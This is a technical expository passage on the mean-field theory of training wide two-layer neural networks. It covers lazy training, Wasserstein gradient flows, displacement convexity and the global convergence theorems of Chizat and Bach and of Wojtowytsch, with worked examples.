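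| Chizat and Bach | gradient flow with exact gradients | differentiable, with gradients that grow at most linearly | any positions in a suitable fixed set whose distribution converges to μ_0 | convergence, without a rate |

None of these sets of assumptions covers a ReLU network with its usual parameters, because the gradient of a ReLU neuron jumps where the neuron switches on. Chizat and Bach avoid this problem by replacing each inner weight v with v|v| and giving each neuron a fixed sign. The new network can represent the same functions, and its neurons are differentiable. Their theorem is the only one of the four stated for general smooth losses, and it does not require random initial weights.

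When each training step uses a fresh example, the theorems apply to the population loss. They also apply to the empirical loss if each step draws an example at random from a fixed training set, since the training set is then the data distribution.

The step size determines how much data the limit needs. Sirignano and Spiliopoulos keep the learning rate constant, so the factor 1/m in the output makes each neuron's steps smaller as the network grows. One unit of time then takes m steps and m fresh examples. Mei and colleagues instead let each neuron take steps of size ε that do not depend on the width. For bounded training time T, the gap between F_m and F(μ_t) is at most of order

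e^(CT) √(max(1/m, ε)) √(d + log(m/ε)),

with high probability. The limit is therefore accurate when m is much larger than d and ε much smaller than 1/d, and the number of examples, T/ε, need not grow with m.

The 2019 coupling argument removed d from the condition on the width. If training changes only the inner weights, the part of the error due to finite width is of order e^(KT)√(log m/m), where K depends on the regularity of the neurons and the data but not on d. If training also changes the outer weights, the exponent becomes KT³. The step size must still be much smaller than 1/d. The bounds grow exponentially with T, so they are of little use for long training runs. *Uniform-in-Time Weak Propagation-of-Chaos in Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) is part of a line of work on errors at long times.

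Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden also found that the output of a finite network deviates from the limit by a random amount of order 1/√m, and that under certain conditions these deviations shrink to order 1/m late in training. Their arguments were formal rather than rigorous, but according to *Quantifying Uncertainty In Wide Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2026), later papers proved a central limit theorem for these deviations throughout training.

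Sirignano and Spiliopoulos tested the limit on MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits. They trained networks with 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 250,000 hidden neurons and plotted histograms of the output weights. The histograms for the three widest networks were nearly identical, even though each network started from different random weights. This result is evidence that a limit exists, but not that the limit is a global minimum.

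### Two Gaussians with the same mean

The continuity equation describes a density in d + 1 dimensions, which is too many for a numerical solution unless the problem has some symmetry. Mei and colleagues therefore chose a rotationally symmetric classification problem. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input x is Gaussian with mean zero and the same standard deviation in every direction, 1 + Δ if y = +1 and 1 − Δ if y = −1. No linear classifier can separate the two classes because their means coincide. The length of x makes them easy to tell apart, but the network has to learn to use it.

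The network has no outer weights, so a neuron is just a vector w, and σ is flat, then rises in a straight line, then is flat again. For a neuron of length r, the product w·x is Gaussian with standard deviation r(1 + Δ) or r(1 − Δ). Writing G for a standard Gaussian variable, this gives

V(w) = ½E[σ(r(1 − Δ)G)] − ½E[σ(r(1 + Δ)G)],

which depends on w only through r. Suppose that the distribution of neurons looks the same in every direction, as it does for a Gaussian start. Then the interaction term also depends only on r, and so does F′(μ). Its gradient points directly towards or away from the origin, so neurons change their length but not their direction, and the distribution keeps its symmetry. The whole flow reduces to an equation for the density ρ_t of r:

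∂_tρ_t = ∂_r(ρ_t∂_rψ(r; ρ_t)),

where ψ is F′(μ_t) as a function of r. No finite network can have this symmetry, since a finite set of points in the plane or in higher dimensions changes under most rotations unless they all lie at the origin. The reduction is therefore available only in the limit.

Mei and colleagues compared this equation with a network of 32,000 weights (d = 40, m = 800), trained at Δ = 0.8 by stochastic gradient descent with step size 10⁻⁶. At several times during training, a histogram of the lengths of the 800 weight vectors closely matched the numerical solution for the one-dimensional density. The final loss was also close to the minimum of F over symmetric distributions. In high dimension, the minimizing distribution puts all neurons on a single sphere for Δ up to about 0.47, and their lengths vary for larger Δ.

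They also proved that training succeeds on this problem if the initial lengths have a bounded density and the initial loss is below that of a network that always outputs 0. For any tolerance η and large enough d, a network with at least C_0d neurons then reaches a loss within η of the minimum after a number of steps proportional to d. The proof first analyses the limit equation for infinite d and then transfers the result to finite networks. It does not show how C_0 or the training time depends on η. In a harder version of the problem, the classes differ only in some directions, which the network has to find. For this version, the 2019 bounds reduced the required number of neurons from a multiple of d to a constant.

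This success depends on the activation function. Mei and colleagues repeated the experiment with d = 320, Δ = 0.5 and an activation that dips from −2.5 to −4 before rising to 7.5. They drew the initial weights from Gaussians with two different variances. One variance led to a low loss and the other to a high one, and the one-dimensional equation predicted both outcomes. A wide network can therefore follow the mean-field limit closely and still end with a high loss, because the limit can converge to a bad distribution.

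### How far a neuron moves

Fang and colleagues write the output as α/m times the sum of the φ(θ_j; x). Mean-field theory needs the factor 1/m, so it keeps α constant. The other common choice, α = √m, puts a factor 1/√m in front of the sum. Because m random terms of either sign add up to about √m, this choice gives the untrained network an output of order 1.

Suppose that training has to change the output by 1. All the neurons can contribute in the same direction, so each needs to change its own φ by only about 1/α. With α = 1, this change is of order 1, however wide the network is. With α = √m, it is of order 1/√m, so each neuron moves less as the network gets wider, although the full parameter vector still moves a distance of order 1.

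In the linear example, the neurons follow the same paths for every α, but training stops when αp = 1 instead of p = 1, so (e^(2s) − e^(−2s))/2 = 1/α at that point. Under mean-field scaling (α = 1), every neuron moves by between 36% and 55% of its initial length. If α = √m and the initial output is zero, s is about 0.005 with 10,000 neurons, and each neuron moves by about 0.5% of its initial length. With a million neurons, it moves by about 0.05%.

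When neurons barely move, the network stays close to its linearisation, the function obtained by replacing each φ with its first-order approximation around the starting weights. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, call this lazy training. They show that any smooth model, not only a neural network, becomes lazy if its output starts at zero and is multiplied by a large enough α. Over a fixed training time, the model's parameters then move by an amount of order 1/α. For a two-layer network with a general factor β(m) in front of the sum, they find that training becomes lazy whenever mβ(m) goes to infinity. The mean-field factor 1/m is the borderline case, because mβ(m) then stays at 1.

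One equation can also describe both regimes. Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari added α to the continuity equation and showed that, for large α, its solution at first follows the linearised network, with an error that grows at most like d^(3/2)t²/α when the outer weights stay fixed. They concluded that training is lazy early on and follows the mean-field description on longer time scales.

### What lazy training proves

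A linearised network with squared error has a convex loss, which leads to a short proof that training reaches zero empirical loss. Let r be the vector of the n residuals f(x_i) − y_i, and let K_t be the neural tangent kernel on the training set at time t, which is the n × n matrix whose entry (i, k) is the average of ∇φ(θ; x_i)·∇φ(θ; x_k) over the neurons. With suitably scaled time, gradient flow gives r′ = −K_t r/n.

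1. Suppose that the smallest eigenvalue of K_0 is λ > 0. This requires at least n parameters.
2. As long as the smallest eigenvalue of K_t stays above λ/2, the length of r shrinks at least as fast as e^(−λt/(2n)).
3. A neuron's speed is at most G‖r‖/(α√n), where G bounds the gradients of φ near the start. Adding this up over time, no neuron ever moves further than 2G√n‖r_0‖/(αλ).
4. If α is large enough, this distance is too short for the smallest eigenvalue to fall to λ/2. The condition in step 2 therefore never fails, and the loss converges to zero.

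Chizat and colleagues prove a general version for any differentiable model with a strongly convex loss. According to *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026), proofs of this type also cover deep networks, but mean-field theory still has no guarantee of global convergence for finite networks under realistic assumptions.

This is a third approach to proving global convergence. It requires no information about critical points far from the start, as landscape analysis would, so the spurious minima of wide networks are not an obstacle. Unlike mean-field proofs, it also doesn't require neurons to move to useful positions, because the network fits the data with its initial random features. In the linear example, the kernel is the average of a² + w², which grows from 2 to 2.83 under mean-field scaling but only from 2 to 2.0001 with α = √m and 10,000 neurons.

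Fixed features limit what the approach can explain. If the model has too few parameters to fit every possible output, as always happens with the population loss and a finite network, Chizat and colleagues guarantee only a local minimum. In one experiment, they trained a student with 50 neurons and 100 inputs to match a teacher with three neurons. The population loss ended near zero from small initial weights, but much higher from large ones, which make the network lazy. When the researchers varied the width m, the test error grew with m under the factor 1/√m but stayed close to zero under 1/m.

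The gap is also large on real images. Chizat and colleagues trained two wide convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, both normally and with α = 10⁷. Test accuracy fell from 89.7% to 61.7% for one and from 91.0% to 56.7% for the other, below the 84.2% that an earlier method with random features had reached. The lazy networks reached only 61.0% and 55.0% accuracy on their training data, which Chizat and colleagues attribute to poor conditioning. The proof guarantees convergence at a rate set by λ, and when λ is tiny, a realistic training run ends long before the loss approaches zero.

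Ordinary training also tends to leave the lazy regime. Fang and colleagues found that large learning rates and momentum, which practitioners use routinely, move the weights further from their initial values. Weight decay does too, because it pulls them towards zero. In their experiments with 1,000 neurons, the linearised network matched the real one almost perfectly on simple synthetic data but deviated noticeably on MNIST.

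A network can learn features even when each neuron moves only slightly. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) gives an example in which the change in each neuron vanishes with width but the change in the whole layer does not. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes how the same finite network can learn features when its output is scaled down and train almost linearly when its output is scaled up, so the distinction does not depend on infinite width.

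## Training as a gradient flow in optimal-transport distance

The continuity equation describes steepest descent of F when distance between distributions is measured in W2. In this distance, training can stall even though F is convex in μ, because convexity concerns mixtures of distributions, while neurons can only move continuously.

### The distance between two distributions of neurons

A transport plan from μ to ν moves the mass of μ so that it ends up distributed as ν. W2(μ, ν) is the square root of the smallest average squared distance that the mass can travel under such a plan.

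Suppose that a neuron has one parameter, that μ has half its mass at 0 and half at 1, and that ν has half at 1 and half at 2. One plan leaves the mass at 1 in place and sends the mass at 0 to 2, which gives an average squared distance of ½ · 4 = 2. Another plan moves all the mass by 1, which gives an average of 1. No plan has a smaller average, because the mean has to move by 1, so W2(μ, ν) = 1. Because the distances are squared, many short moves give a smaller average than a few long ones with the same total distance.

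For two networks of the same width, there is always an optimal transport plan that matches neurons one to one. W2² is then the average squared distance between matched neurons, and it does not depend on how the neurons are numbered.

### Steepest descent in W2

In a short time τ, ordinary gradient flow on a function h moves from x_t approximately to the point x that minimises h(x) + ‖x − x_t‖²/(2τ). A Wasserstein gradient flow replaces points by distributions and the ordinary distance by W2. Its small-step form chooses μ_{t+τ} to minimise

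F(μ) + W2(μ, μ_t)²/(2τ),

and the flow is the limit as τ goes to zero. Peyré (2025), in *Optimal and Diffusion Transports in Machine Learning*, describes this scheme as the analogue of the implicit Euler method, a standard way to compute gradient flows.

The velocity of each neuron follows from this form. Suppose that the neurons at θ move by τv(θ).

1. To first order, the loss changes by τ times the average of ∇F′(μ_t)(θ)·v(θ) over μ_t.
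2. For small τ, and if v is itself the gradient of some function, W2² is τ² times the average of ‖v(θ)‖². The distance term is therefore τ/2 times that average.
3. The sum of the two terms is lowest when v(θ) = −∇F′(μ_t)(θ) at every position θ that has neurons.

In the continuity equation, a neuron at θ moves with velocity −∇F′(μ_t)(θ). The loss therefore falls at a rate equal to the average of ‖∇F′(μ_t)(θ)‖² over the neurons, and it stops falling only when no neuron moves. Chizat and Bach prove that, under their assumptions, exactly one such flow starts from each suitable initial distribution.

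Steepest descent does not necessarily lead to the nearest minimum. In the linear example of the previous section, training moves the initial Gaussian by a W2 distance of 0.659, but the nearest distribution with zero loss is 0.650 away.

### Stationary distributions and optimal ones

A distribution is stationary if the flow that starts there never moves, and globally optimal if no other distribution has a lower loss. For a convex loss, Chizat and Bach state the following conditions for non-negative measures of any total mass.

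| | Where μ has neurons | Everywhere else |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary | ∇F′(μ) = 0 | no condition |
| Globally optimal | F′(μ) = 0 | F′(μ) ≥ 0 |

Every optimal distribution μ is stationary because F′(μ) is at its minimum wherever there are neurons, so its gradient is zero there. A stationary distribution is not always optimal, because stationarity does not constrain F′(μ) where there are no neurons.

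The optimality condition is sufficient because F is convex. For any ν,

F(ν) ≥ F(μ) + ∫F′(μ)dν − ∫F′(μ)dμ.

If the condition holds, the last integral is zero and the one before it is at least zero, so F(ν) ≥ F(μ). The condition is also necessary, because adding a little mass where F′(μ) is negative would lower the loss. When the total mass must be 1, the condition is that F′(μ) takes its lowest value wherever μ has neurons. The two versions agree for neurons with a trainable outer weight a, because then F′(μ)(a, w) = a·g(w), where g(w) is the average of (f_μ(x) − y)σ(w·x). This function has no lowest value unless g is zero everywhere.

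As an example, take neurons a tanh(wx), inputs +1 and −1, labels y = x and half the mean squared error. Let q be the average of a tanh(w) over the neurons. The network computes qx, the loss is (1 − q)²/2, and

F′(μ)(a, w) = −(1 − q) a tanh(w).

If all the mass is at (0, 0), then q = 0 and the loss is 1/2. The gradient of F′(μ) is (−tanh(w), −a(1 − tanh²(w))), which is zero at (0, 0), so this distribution is stationary. But F′(μ) at (1, 1) is −tanh(1) ≈ −0.76, so the distribution is not optimal. The loss would be zero if all neurons were at about (1.31, 1). In this example, no other stationary distribution has a positive loss, since the gradient of a tanh(w) is zero only at the origin.

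### How a convex loss can have many places to stop

Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden write in their abstract that the neurons' distribution "descends on a convex landscape towards the global minimum". Chizat and Bach, who study the same kind of loss, write that their objective has many local minima in the space of measures. The two statements are consistent because they refer to different kinds of small changes to the distribution.

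A network with one training example shows the difference. The input and the label are both 1, each neuron has one parameter θ and no outer weight, and the activation is σ(z) = cos(2z) − cos(z). This function is 0 at z = 0, falls to −1.125 at about 1.32, returns to 0 at about 2.09 and rises to 2 at π. If a fraction p of the neurons is at π and the rest are at 0, the output is 2p and the loss is (1 − 2p)²/2, which is convex in p and has its minimum at p = 1/2.

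However, σ has zero slope at both 0 and π, so no neuron moves and every distribution on this line is stationary, even though the loss along the line is convex. To follow the convex curve down to p = 1/2, neurons would have to jump from 0 to π without passing through the positions in between.

Mei and colleagues point out that as long as the neurons occupy two separate regions, the share of mass in each cannot change. Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden note that the flow has more stationary points than F has minimisers.

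The local minima are real if "local" means that no neuron moves far. In the cosine example, if every neuron stays within 2.09 of 0, the output is zero or negative and the loss is at least 1/2. The distribution with all neurons at 0 is therefore a local minimum in this sense, but not in W2 distance.

### Moving a small fraction of the neurons

Suppose μ is not optimal, and let ν be a distribution with lower loss. If we take a fraction ε of the mass of μ, in proportion to μ, and transport it to ν, the new distribution is (1 − ε)μ + εν.

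- **Loss:** By convexity, the loss falls by at least ε(F(μ) − F(ν)).
- **Distance:** The rest of the mass stays put, so the plan costs ε·W2(μ, ν)². The new distribution is therefore at most √ε·W2(μ, ν) away from μ.

Because ε can be arbitrarily small, every W2 neighborhood of μ contains a distribution with a lower loss. A convex F therefore has no spurious local minima in W2.

The loss falls by order ε while the distance grows by order √ε, so the decrease in loss is proportional to the squared distance. A stationary distribution that is not optimal therefore resembles a strict saddle, where the loss falls in the same way.

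In the tanh example, moving 1% of the neurons from (0, 0) to (1, 1) raises q from 0 to 0.0076 and lowers the loss by 0.0076. The squared distance is 0.01 · 2 = 0.02. Moving only 0.01% of the neurons makes both the loss decrease and the squared distance about a hundred times smaller.

The small-step form shows why the flow nevertheless stays at the saddle point (0, 0). Because a tanh(w) is at most (a² + w²)/2, changing the distribution lowers the loss by at most W2²/2. The distance term adds W2²/(2τ), which is larger whenever τ is below 1, so the best small step is not to move.

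The resemblance is limited because a slight disturbance is not always enough to escape. It is enough in the tanh example, where shifting all the neurons from (0, 0) to (0.1, 0.1) also covers a squared distance of 0.02 and lowers the loss by 0.0099, more than the long move of a few neurons did. From there the flow continues to lower the loss.

In the cosine example, all neurons that start less than 1.32 from 0 return to 0, and the loss returns to 1/2. Mei and colleagues prove more generally that if all the mass is at one stationary position and F′(μ) curves upward there in every direction, any distribution concentrated close enough to that position converges back to it exponentially fast. The curvature condition holds in the cosine example, where the second derivative of F′(μ) at 0 is 3.

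This limit also applies to methods that extend saddle-escape theorems to distributions. *Transformers Learn Nonlinear Features In Context* (2024) extends the avoidance theorem for strict saddles to Wasserstein gradient flows, counting two distributions as close if moving all the mass of one slightly along a vector field gives the other. In *Hessian-guided Perturbed Wasserstein Gradient Flows for Escaping Saddle Points*, Yamamoto, Kim and Suzuki (2025) push the distribution along a random vector field whenever it comes near a saddle, and prove that this method reaches a second-order optimal point even if F is not convex. A small push of this kind would free the tanh network from (0, 0) but not the cosine network from 0, which already satisfies the second-order condition because every small movement of the neurons there raises the loss.

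A better start helps the cosine network only in part. If a tenth of the neurons start between 1.32 and π and the others start close to 0, the tenth moves to π, the output becomes 0.2 and training ends with a loss of 0.32. The neurons at π cannot make up for the others because, without an outer weight, each neuron can contribute at most 2. Outer weights that can keep growing remove this limit, and they are central to the theorem that a convergent flow can end only at a global minimum.

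### What a finite network has to do

A network with m neurons cannot move an arbitrarily small fraction of its mass. The least it can move is one whole neuron, and moving a neuron by a fixed distance D is a short step in W2, of length D/√m, but a long one in parameter space. The spurious local minima that exist at every width are therefore consistent with there being none in W2. A small ball around such a minimum in parameter space may contain no better network, but a ball of the same radius in W2 does contain one if the network is wide enough.

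The route to the better network can lead uphill. If one neuron moves from θ_0 to θ and the others stay put, the loss changes by

[F′(μ)(θ) − F′(μ)(θ_0)]/m + E[(φ(θ; x) − φ(θ_0; x))²]/(2m²).

On the way, the neuron may have to cross positions where F′(μ) is higher than at θ_0, which creates a barrier of height of order 1/m. In the cosine example with 100 neurons at 0, moving one of them raises the loss from 0.5 to about 0.5113 at position 1.32 and then lowers it to 0.4802 at π. Fifty neurons have to cross before the loss reaches zero. With 10,000 neurons, the first barrier is only about 0.0001 high, but gradient flow still cannot cross it because it never raises the loss.

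Trainable outer weights lower the barrier further. At a critical point, the derivative of the loss with respect to each outer weight is zero, so g(w) = 0 for every neuron. Reducing one neuron's outer weight from a to 0 then raises the loss by only a²E[σ(w·x)²]/(2m²). The idle neuron can then move without changing the loss, as in the proofs about spurious valleys, and its outer weight can grow again with whichever sign lowers the loss. The barrier along this route is of order 1/m², and it disappears if the other neurons can compensate for the lost output, as they can in the softplus example with labels 1/2, 2 and 1/2. Gradient flow does not take this route because the route starts flat or uphill.

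### Convexity along the paths that neurons can take

Since neurons have to travel, it would help if the loss were convex along transport paths. The shortest path in W2 from μ_0 to μ_1 moves every bit of mass in a straight line and at constant speed to its destination under the cheapest plan. F is displacement convex if, for every such path (μ_s) and every s between 0 and 1,

F(μ_s) ≤ (1 − s)F(μ_0) + sF(μ_1).

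F is strongly displacement convex with constant λ > 0 if the displacement convexity inequality still holds after subtracting λs(1 − s)W2(μ_0, μ_1)²/2 from its right-hand side. F then has at most one minimiser. F decreases along the path from any other distribution to that minimiser, so there are no spurious local minima. The flow approaches the minimum exponentially fast.

The property fails in the tanh example. A network has zero loss if all its neurons are at (1.31, 1) or if they are all at (−1.31, −1). An equal mixture of these two distributions also has zero loss, as convexity in μ requires. But halfway along the transport path between the two distributions, all the neurons are at (0, 0) and the loss is 1/2.

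Displacement convexity almost always fails for ordinary networks. *Linear convergence of proximal descent schemes on the Wasserstein space* (2024) points out that if F were displacement convex, the finite-width loss F_m would have to be convex. When two networks differ only by tiny movements of distinct neurons, the straight line between their parameters is also the shortest path in W2, so F_m would be convex along every short segment and therefore everywhere. *Statistical optimal transport* (2024) also notes that the loss of a two-layer network is not displacement convex in general.

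Javanmard, Mondelli and Montanari (2019), in *Analysis of a Two-Layer Neural Network via Displacement Convexity*, found a model in which the property holds in a limit. Their network is an average of m bumps of width δ, each centred at a trainable position w_j:

f(x) = (1/m) [K_δ(x − w_1) + … + K_δ(x − w_m)]

Javanmard and colleagues deliberately gave the bumps no outer weights, because in a very wide network fitting the outer weights alone would be enough to reach zero loss, and that is a convex problem. The inputs are uniformly distributed on a bounded convex region, and the centres must stay inside it. The target function f* is non-negative, integrates to 1 and is strongly concave with constant α.

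For δ > 0, the loss is not displacement convex, because the interaction between two neurons depends on how much their bumps overlap. This overlap is a bump-shaped function of the distance between the centres, so it is not convex.

As δ shrinks to zero, the network's output approaches the density ρ of the centres. Up to a constant factor, half the loss then becomes

½∫(f* − ρ)² = ½∫f*² − ∫f*ρ + ½∫ρ².

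The first term is constant. The second is the average of −f* over the neurons, which is strongly convex along straight-line movements because −f* is strongly convex. The third term measures crowding and is displacement convex by a theorem of McCann. For example, in one dimension, a uniform distribution on an interval of length ℓ has ∫ρ² = 1/ℓ. The transport path between two uniform distributions changes ℓ at a constant rate. Since 1/ℓ is a convex function of ℓ, ∫ρ² is convex along this path.

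In this limit, each neuron moves with velocity ∇f* − ∇ρ, toward higher values of the target f* and away from regions where the neuron density ρ is high, until ρ = f*. The density follows an equation that physicists use to model gas spreading through a porous medium. With suitably scaled time, the loss shrinks at least as fast as e^(−2αt), a rate independent of the dimension.

Javanmard and colleagues then transfer the result to stochastic gradient descent with a finite number of bumps. The loss follows the same exponential bound, up to an error that vanishes as the network widens, the step size shrinks and the bumps narrow, with these limits taken in a suitable order. The proof adds Gaussian noise to the steps to keep the density smooth, but the simulations worked without it.

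In one simulation, Javanmard and colleagues trained 200 bumps of width δ = 1/5, 1/10 or 1/20 to fit a concave function on the interval [−1, 1]. The loss followed the predicted curve, then levelled off at a positive value that was smaller for narrower bumps. With 2,000 bumps in two dimensions, the loss was already close to the prediction at δ = 1/10. Other runs came close to a global minimum for non-concave targets, so concavity may not be necessary.

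The loss of the finite network probably still has many local minima. In this model, gradient descent avoids them because of the paths that the neurons take, not because the landscape is benign.

The argument depends on two features that ordinary networks lack: the neurons are points in the same space as the inputs, and the bumps are narrow enough for the output to approximate the neurons' density. Javanmard and colleagues give no quantitative bound on the error, and they identify high dimension as the difficult case. Narrow bumps also have to cover the region. Dividing the cube [−1, 1]^d into cells of side 0.2, which suits bumps of radius 1/10, takes 100 cells in two dimensions and ten billion in ten dimensions.

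## When the mean-field flow can only converge to a global minimum

The loss of an ordinary network is not displacement convex, so a proof that training succeeds cannot rely on that property. Chizat and Bach instead used the fact that a neuron's weights can grow. If the distribution of neurons converged to one that was not optimal, some weights would grow without bound, which contradicts the convergence.

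### The two theorems

A function is positively p-homogeneous if multiplying its argument by any λ > 0 multiplies its value by λ^p. A ReLU neuron aσ(w·x) is 2-homogeneous in its parameters, because scaling both a and w by λ scales the output by λ². A sigmoid neuron is 1-homogeneous in its outer weight only, because doubling w does not multiply the output by a fixed factor. Chizat and Bach call such neurons partially 1-homogeneous, and prove one theorem for them and another for 2-homogeneous neurons.

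Both theorems assume that the loss is a smooth convex function of the network's output and that neurons are differentiable in their parameters. They also need a technical condition on regular values, explained below. The requirements on the initial distribution μ_0 differ:

- For 2-homogeneous neurons, μ_0 lies inside a ball, and its support separates a small sphere around the origin from a larger one. This means that every continuous path between the two spheres meets the support. The uniform distribution on a sphere has this property.
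- For partially 1-homogeneous neurons with bounded activation, the outer weights start between −r and r, and the support separates the positions with a = −r from those with a = r. It is enough to set every outer weight to zero and spread the inner weights over the whole space.

In both cases, if μ_t converges in W2, its limit has the lowest loss of all distributions. The theorems also allow a penalty with the same homogeneity as the neurons, such as weight decay in the 2-homogeneous case.

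The result carries over to finite networks whose starting positions approach μ_0 as the width m grows. If the infinite network's loss is within ε/2 of the minimum at time T, then every sufficiently wide finite network has a loss within ε/2 of the infinite network's at that time. The finite network's loss never rises afterwards, so it stays within ε of the minimum.

### Why training cannot settle in the wrong place

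The proof is simplest for squaring neurons without outer weights. Here F′(μ)(w) = wᵀGw, where G is the average of (f_μ(x) − y)xxᵀ over the data, as in the landscape proof for quadratic activation. Each neuron moves with velocity −2Gw. Suppose μ_t converges in W2 to a non-optimal distribution μ.

1. **A negative direction.** Since μ is stationary, Gw = 0 and hence F′(μ)(w) = 0 wherever μ has neurons. If F′(μ) were non-negative everywhere else, μ would be optimal. So G has a negative eigenvalue. Let −λ be the lowest one.
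2. **A trap.** The velocity −2Gw stretches a neuron's component along the eigenvectors for −λ faster than any other component. Neurons whose directions are close to these eigenvectors therefore stay close to them. Late in training G_t is close to G, and the same holds for the actual velocities.
3. **Growth.** The lengths of the trapped neurons grow roughly like e^(2λt).
4. **Occupancy.** At any finite time, the flow has moved the neurons by an invertible linear map. If μ_0 has neurons in every direction, so does μ_t, and a positive fraction of them is in the trap.
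5. **Contradiction.** The average squared length of the neurons grows without bound. But if μ_t converges in W2, this average stays bounded.

For general 2-homogeneous neurons, the trap is the cone over a set K of unit vectors on which F′(μ) is below some −η < 0. On the boundary of K, the velocity −∇F′(μ) points into K, and it still does after a small change in μ. Homogeneity gives θ·∇F′(μ)(θ) = 2F′(μ)(θ). So once F′(μ_t) is below −η/2 on K, the length of a trapped neuron grows at least as fast as e^(ηt).

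Step 4 becomes a topological argument. If neurons have two parameters, for example, the support of μ_0 might be a closed curve around the origin. The flow can bend this curve but cannot tear it or carry it across the origin, which never moves, so every ray from the origin still meets the curve. Separation can fail in the limit of infinite time, but the proof uses it only at a finite time.

Partially 1-homogeneous neurons require an extra step. Here F′(μ)(a, w) = a·g(w), and a neuron with outer weight a and inner weights w moves according to a′ = −g(w) and w′ = −a∇g(w). If g is below −η on a region K, then once μ_t is close to μ, a increases at a rate of at least η/2 for every neuron with w in K. When a > 0, w descends g and stays in K, but when a < 0, w ascends g and may leave K before a turns positive.

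The separation condition guarantees neurons above every point of K, but at some points all of them may have negative outer weights. The proof therefore uses a point w_0 where g has a local minimum. Since ∇g(w_0) = 0, the inner weights of a neuron very close to w_0 hardly change while its outer weight rises through zero. This takes at most time 2|a|/η, after which the neuron is in the trap.

### What fails without each premise

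**Convex loss.** Step 1 needs convexity to conclude that F′(μ) is negative somewhere. Suppose instead that the loss, as a function of a single output, has two local minima of different depth. If the network's output is at the shallower minimum, the slope of the loss is zero, so F′(μ) is zero for every possible neuron and no neuron moves.

**Homogeneity.** Because the cosine network from the previous section has no outer weights, it can stall at a loss of 0.32 even with a tenth of its neurons at π, where F′(μ) is lowest and the proof needs neurons. If every neuron had a trainable outer weight that started at 1, the outer weights at π would grow to 5 and the output would reach 1.

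**Initial support.** If every neuron in the linear example starts on the line a = −w, they all shrink to the origin, just as a single neuron would. With all neurons at the origin, F′(μ)(a, w) = −aw, which is negative wherever a and w have the same sign, but no neuron ever enters those two quadrants. No finite network satisfies the separation condition, because a path can always pass between finitely many points.

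A value −η is regular if the gradient of F′(μ) is non-zero everywhere that F′(μ) equals −η. (In the 2-homogeneous case, this refers to F′(μ) restricted to the unit sphere.) If the gradient vanished at a boundary point of K, a slight change in F′(μ) could let neurons leave K there. By Sard's theorem, almost every value of a sufficiently smooth function is regular, but the required smoothness increases with the number of parameters. Chizat and Bach consider the condition technical because the known counterexamples are artificial.

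For sigmoid networks, the theorem also requires g to approach a well-behaved limit as w grows in a fixed direction. As w grows, the sigmoid approaches a step function, and g(w) approaches the average residual over the half-space w·x > 0. With a finite training set, this limit jumps when the direction of w changes enough for the half-space's boundary to cross an input, which violates the condition. In practice, the sigmoid theorem therefore applies to the population loss for inputs with a density.

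Proofs that a gradient flow converges usually show that the flow stays in a compact set and that the loss satisfies a Łojasiewicz inequality. Chizat and Bach knew of no general result of this kind for losses that are not displacement convex. Some smooth functions have gradient flows that stay bounded but never converge.

For squaring neurons and a finite training set, the missing proof of convergence is short. All neurons move by the same matrix, w_t = X_t w_0. If μ_0 has neurons in every direction, then X_t, multiplied by a fixed invertible matrix, follows gradient flow for a network of only d neurons, whose loss is a polynomial. If the inputs span the whole space, a bounded loss keeps this network's weights bounded, because the neurons' outputs are never negative and so cannot cancel. The Łojasiewicz inequality then implies that X_t converges, so μ_t converges in W2. Training therefore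 reaches a global minimum, which agrees with the landscape theorem for quadratic networks of width at least d. The argument does not extend to other activations, because their neurons do not all move by the same matrix.

Chizat and Bach also weaken the convergence assumption. In the 2-homogeneous case, only the distribution of neuron directions has to converge, with each neuron weighted by its squared length. In an example from Wojtowytsch's *On the Convergence of Gradient Descent Training for Two-layer ReLU-networks* (2020), a fraction 1/k of the neurons are at distance √k from the origin in a fixed direction, and the rest are at the origin. As k grows, the output and the weighted distribution of directions stay constant, because (1/k)(√k)² = 1, but the distribution of neurons has no limit in W2.

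### ReLU networks with their usual parameters

The proof does not apply directly to ReLU networks, because gradient flow is not well defined at positions with w = 0 and a ≠ 0. If the inputs have a density, averaging over them smooths out the kink of the ReLU everywhere else. Near these positions, however, the derivative with respect to w depends on the half-space of inputs with w·x > 0, which flips when w changes sign, however small w is. The signed-square parameters of Chizat and Bach, described earlier, avoid the problem.

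Wojtowytsch keeps the usual parameters and restricts the initial distribution instead. Every neuron must start with |a| ≤ |w|. As with linear neurons, a² − |w|² stays constant for each neuron along the flow, so a neuron can reach w = 0 only if a = 0 as well, and there the gradient tends continuously to zero. The initial distribution must also put some mass in every open cone inside the region |a| < |w|. Drawing w uniformly from the unit sphere and a uniformly from [−1, 1] satisfies both conditions.

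The theorem assumes a convex loss with bounded slope, or squared error with bounded inputs and labels. It also assumes that the inputs do not concentrate near any hyperplane, which excludes every finite training set. Under these assumptions and a regular-value condition, the loss tends to its lowest possible value if and only if F′(μ_t) converges as t goes to infinity, in which case its limit is zero.

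The advantage over the theorem of Chizat and Bach is that μ_t does not have to converge, and no optimal distribution has to exist. By compactness, F′(μ_t) always converges along some sequence of times, so the only open question is whether different sequences give different limits. The proof tracks the average squared length N_t of the neurons:

1. The W2 distance between μ_s and μ_t is at most √(t − s) times the square root of the drop in loss between the two times. This drop becomes arbitrarily small late in training, so N_t/t tends to zero.
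2. Suppose that F′(μ_t) converges to a function other than zero. This function changes sign with a, so it is negative somewhere, and the trapping argument makes N_t grow exponentially. That contradicts step 1, so the limit must be zero.
3. Suppose that F′(μ_t) converges to zero but the loss stays at least c above its infimum. By homogeneity, N_t changes at the rate −4∫F′(μ_t)dμ_t. Convexity of F then implies that N_t eventually falls at a rate of at least c. This is impossible for ever, because N_t cannot be negative.

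In the other direction, if the loss tends to its infimum, Wojtowytsch shows directly that F′(μ_t) tends to zero.

The regular-value condition has been proven only for two-dimensional inputs, and it may fail in some cases when the input dimension is eight or higher. Without it, the loss still tends to its infimum if and only if F′(μ_t) tends to zero, but a unique limit no longer guarantees that this happens. Whether the limit is generally unique is, according to Wojtowytsch, one of the most relevant open problems in theoretical machine learning. Until it is solved, the theorem's assumption is weaker than the one it replaces but still unverified.

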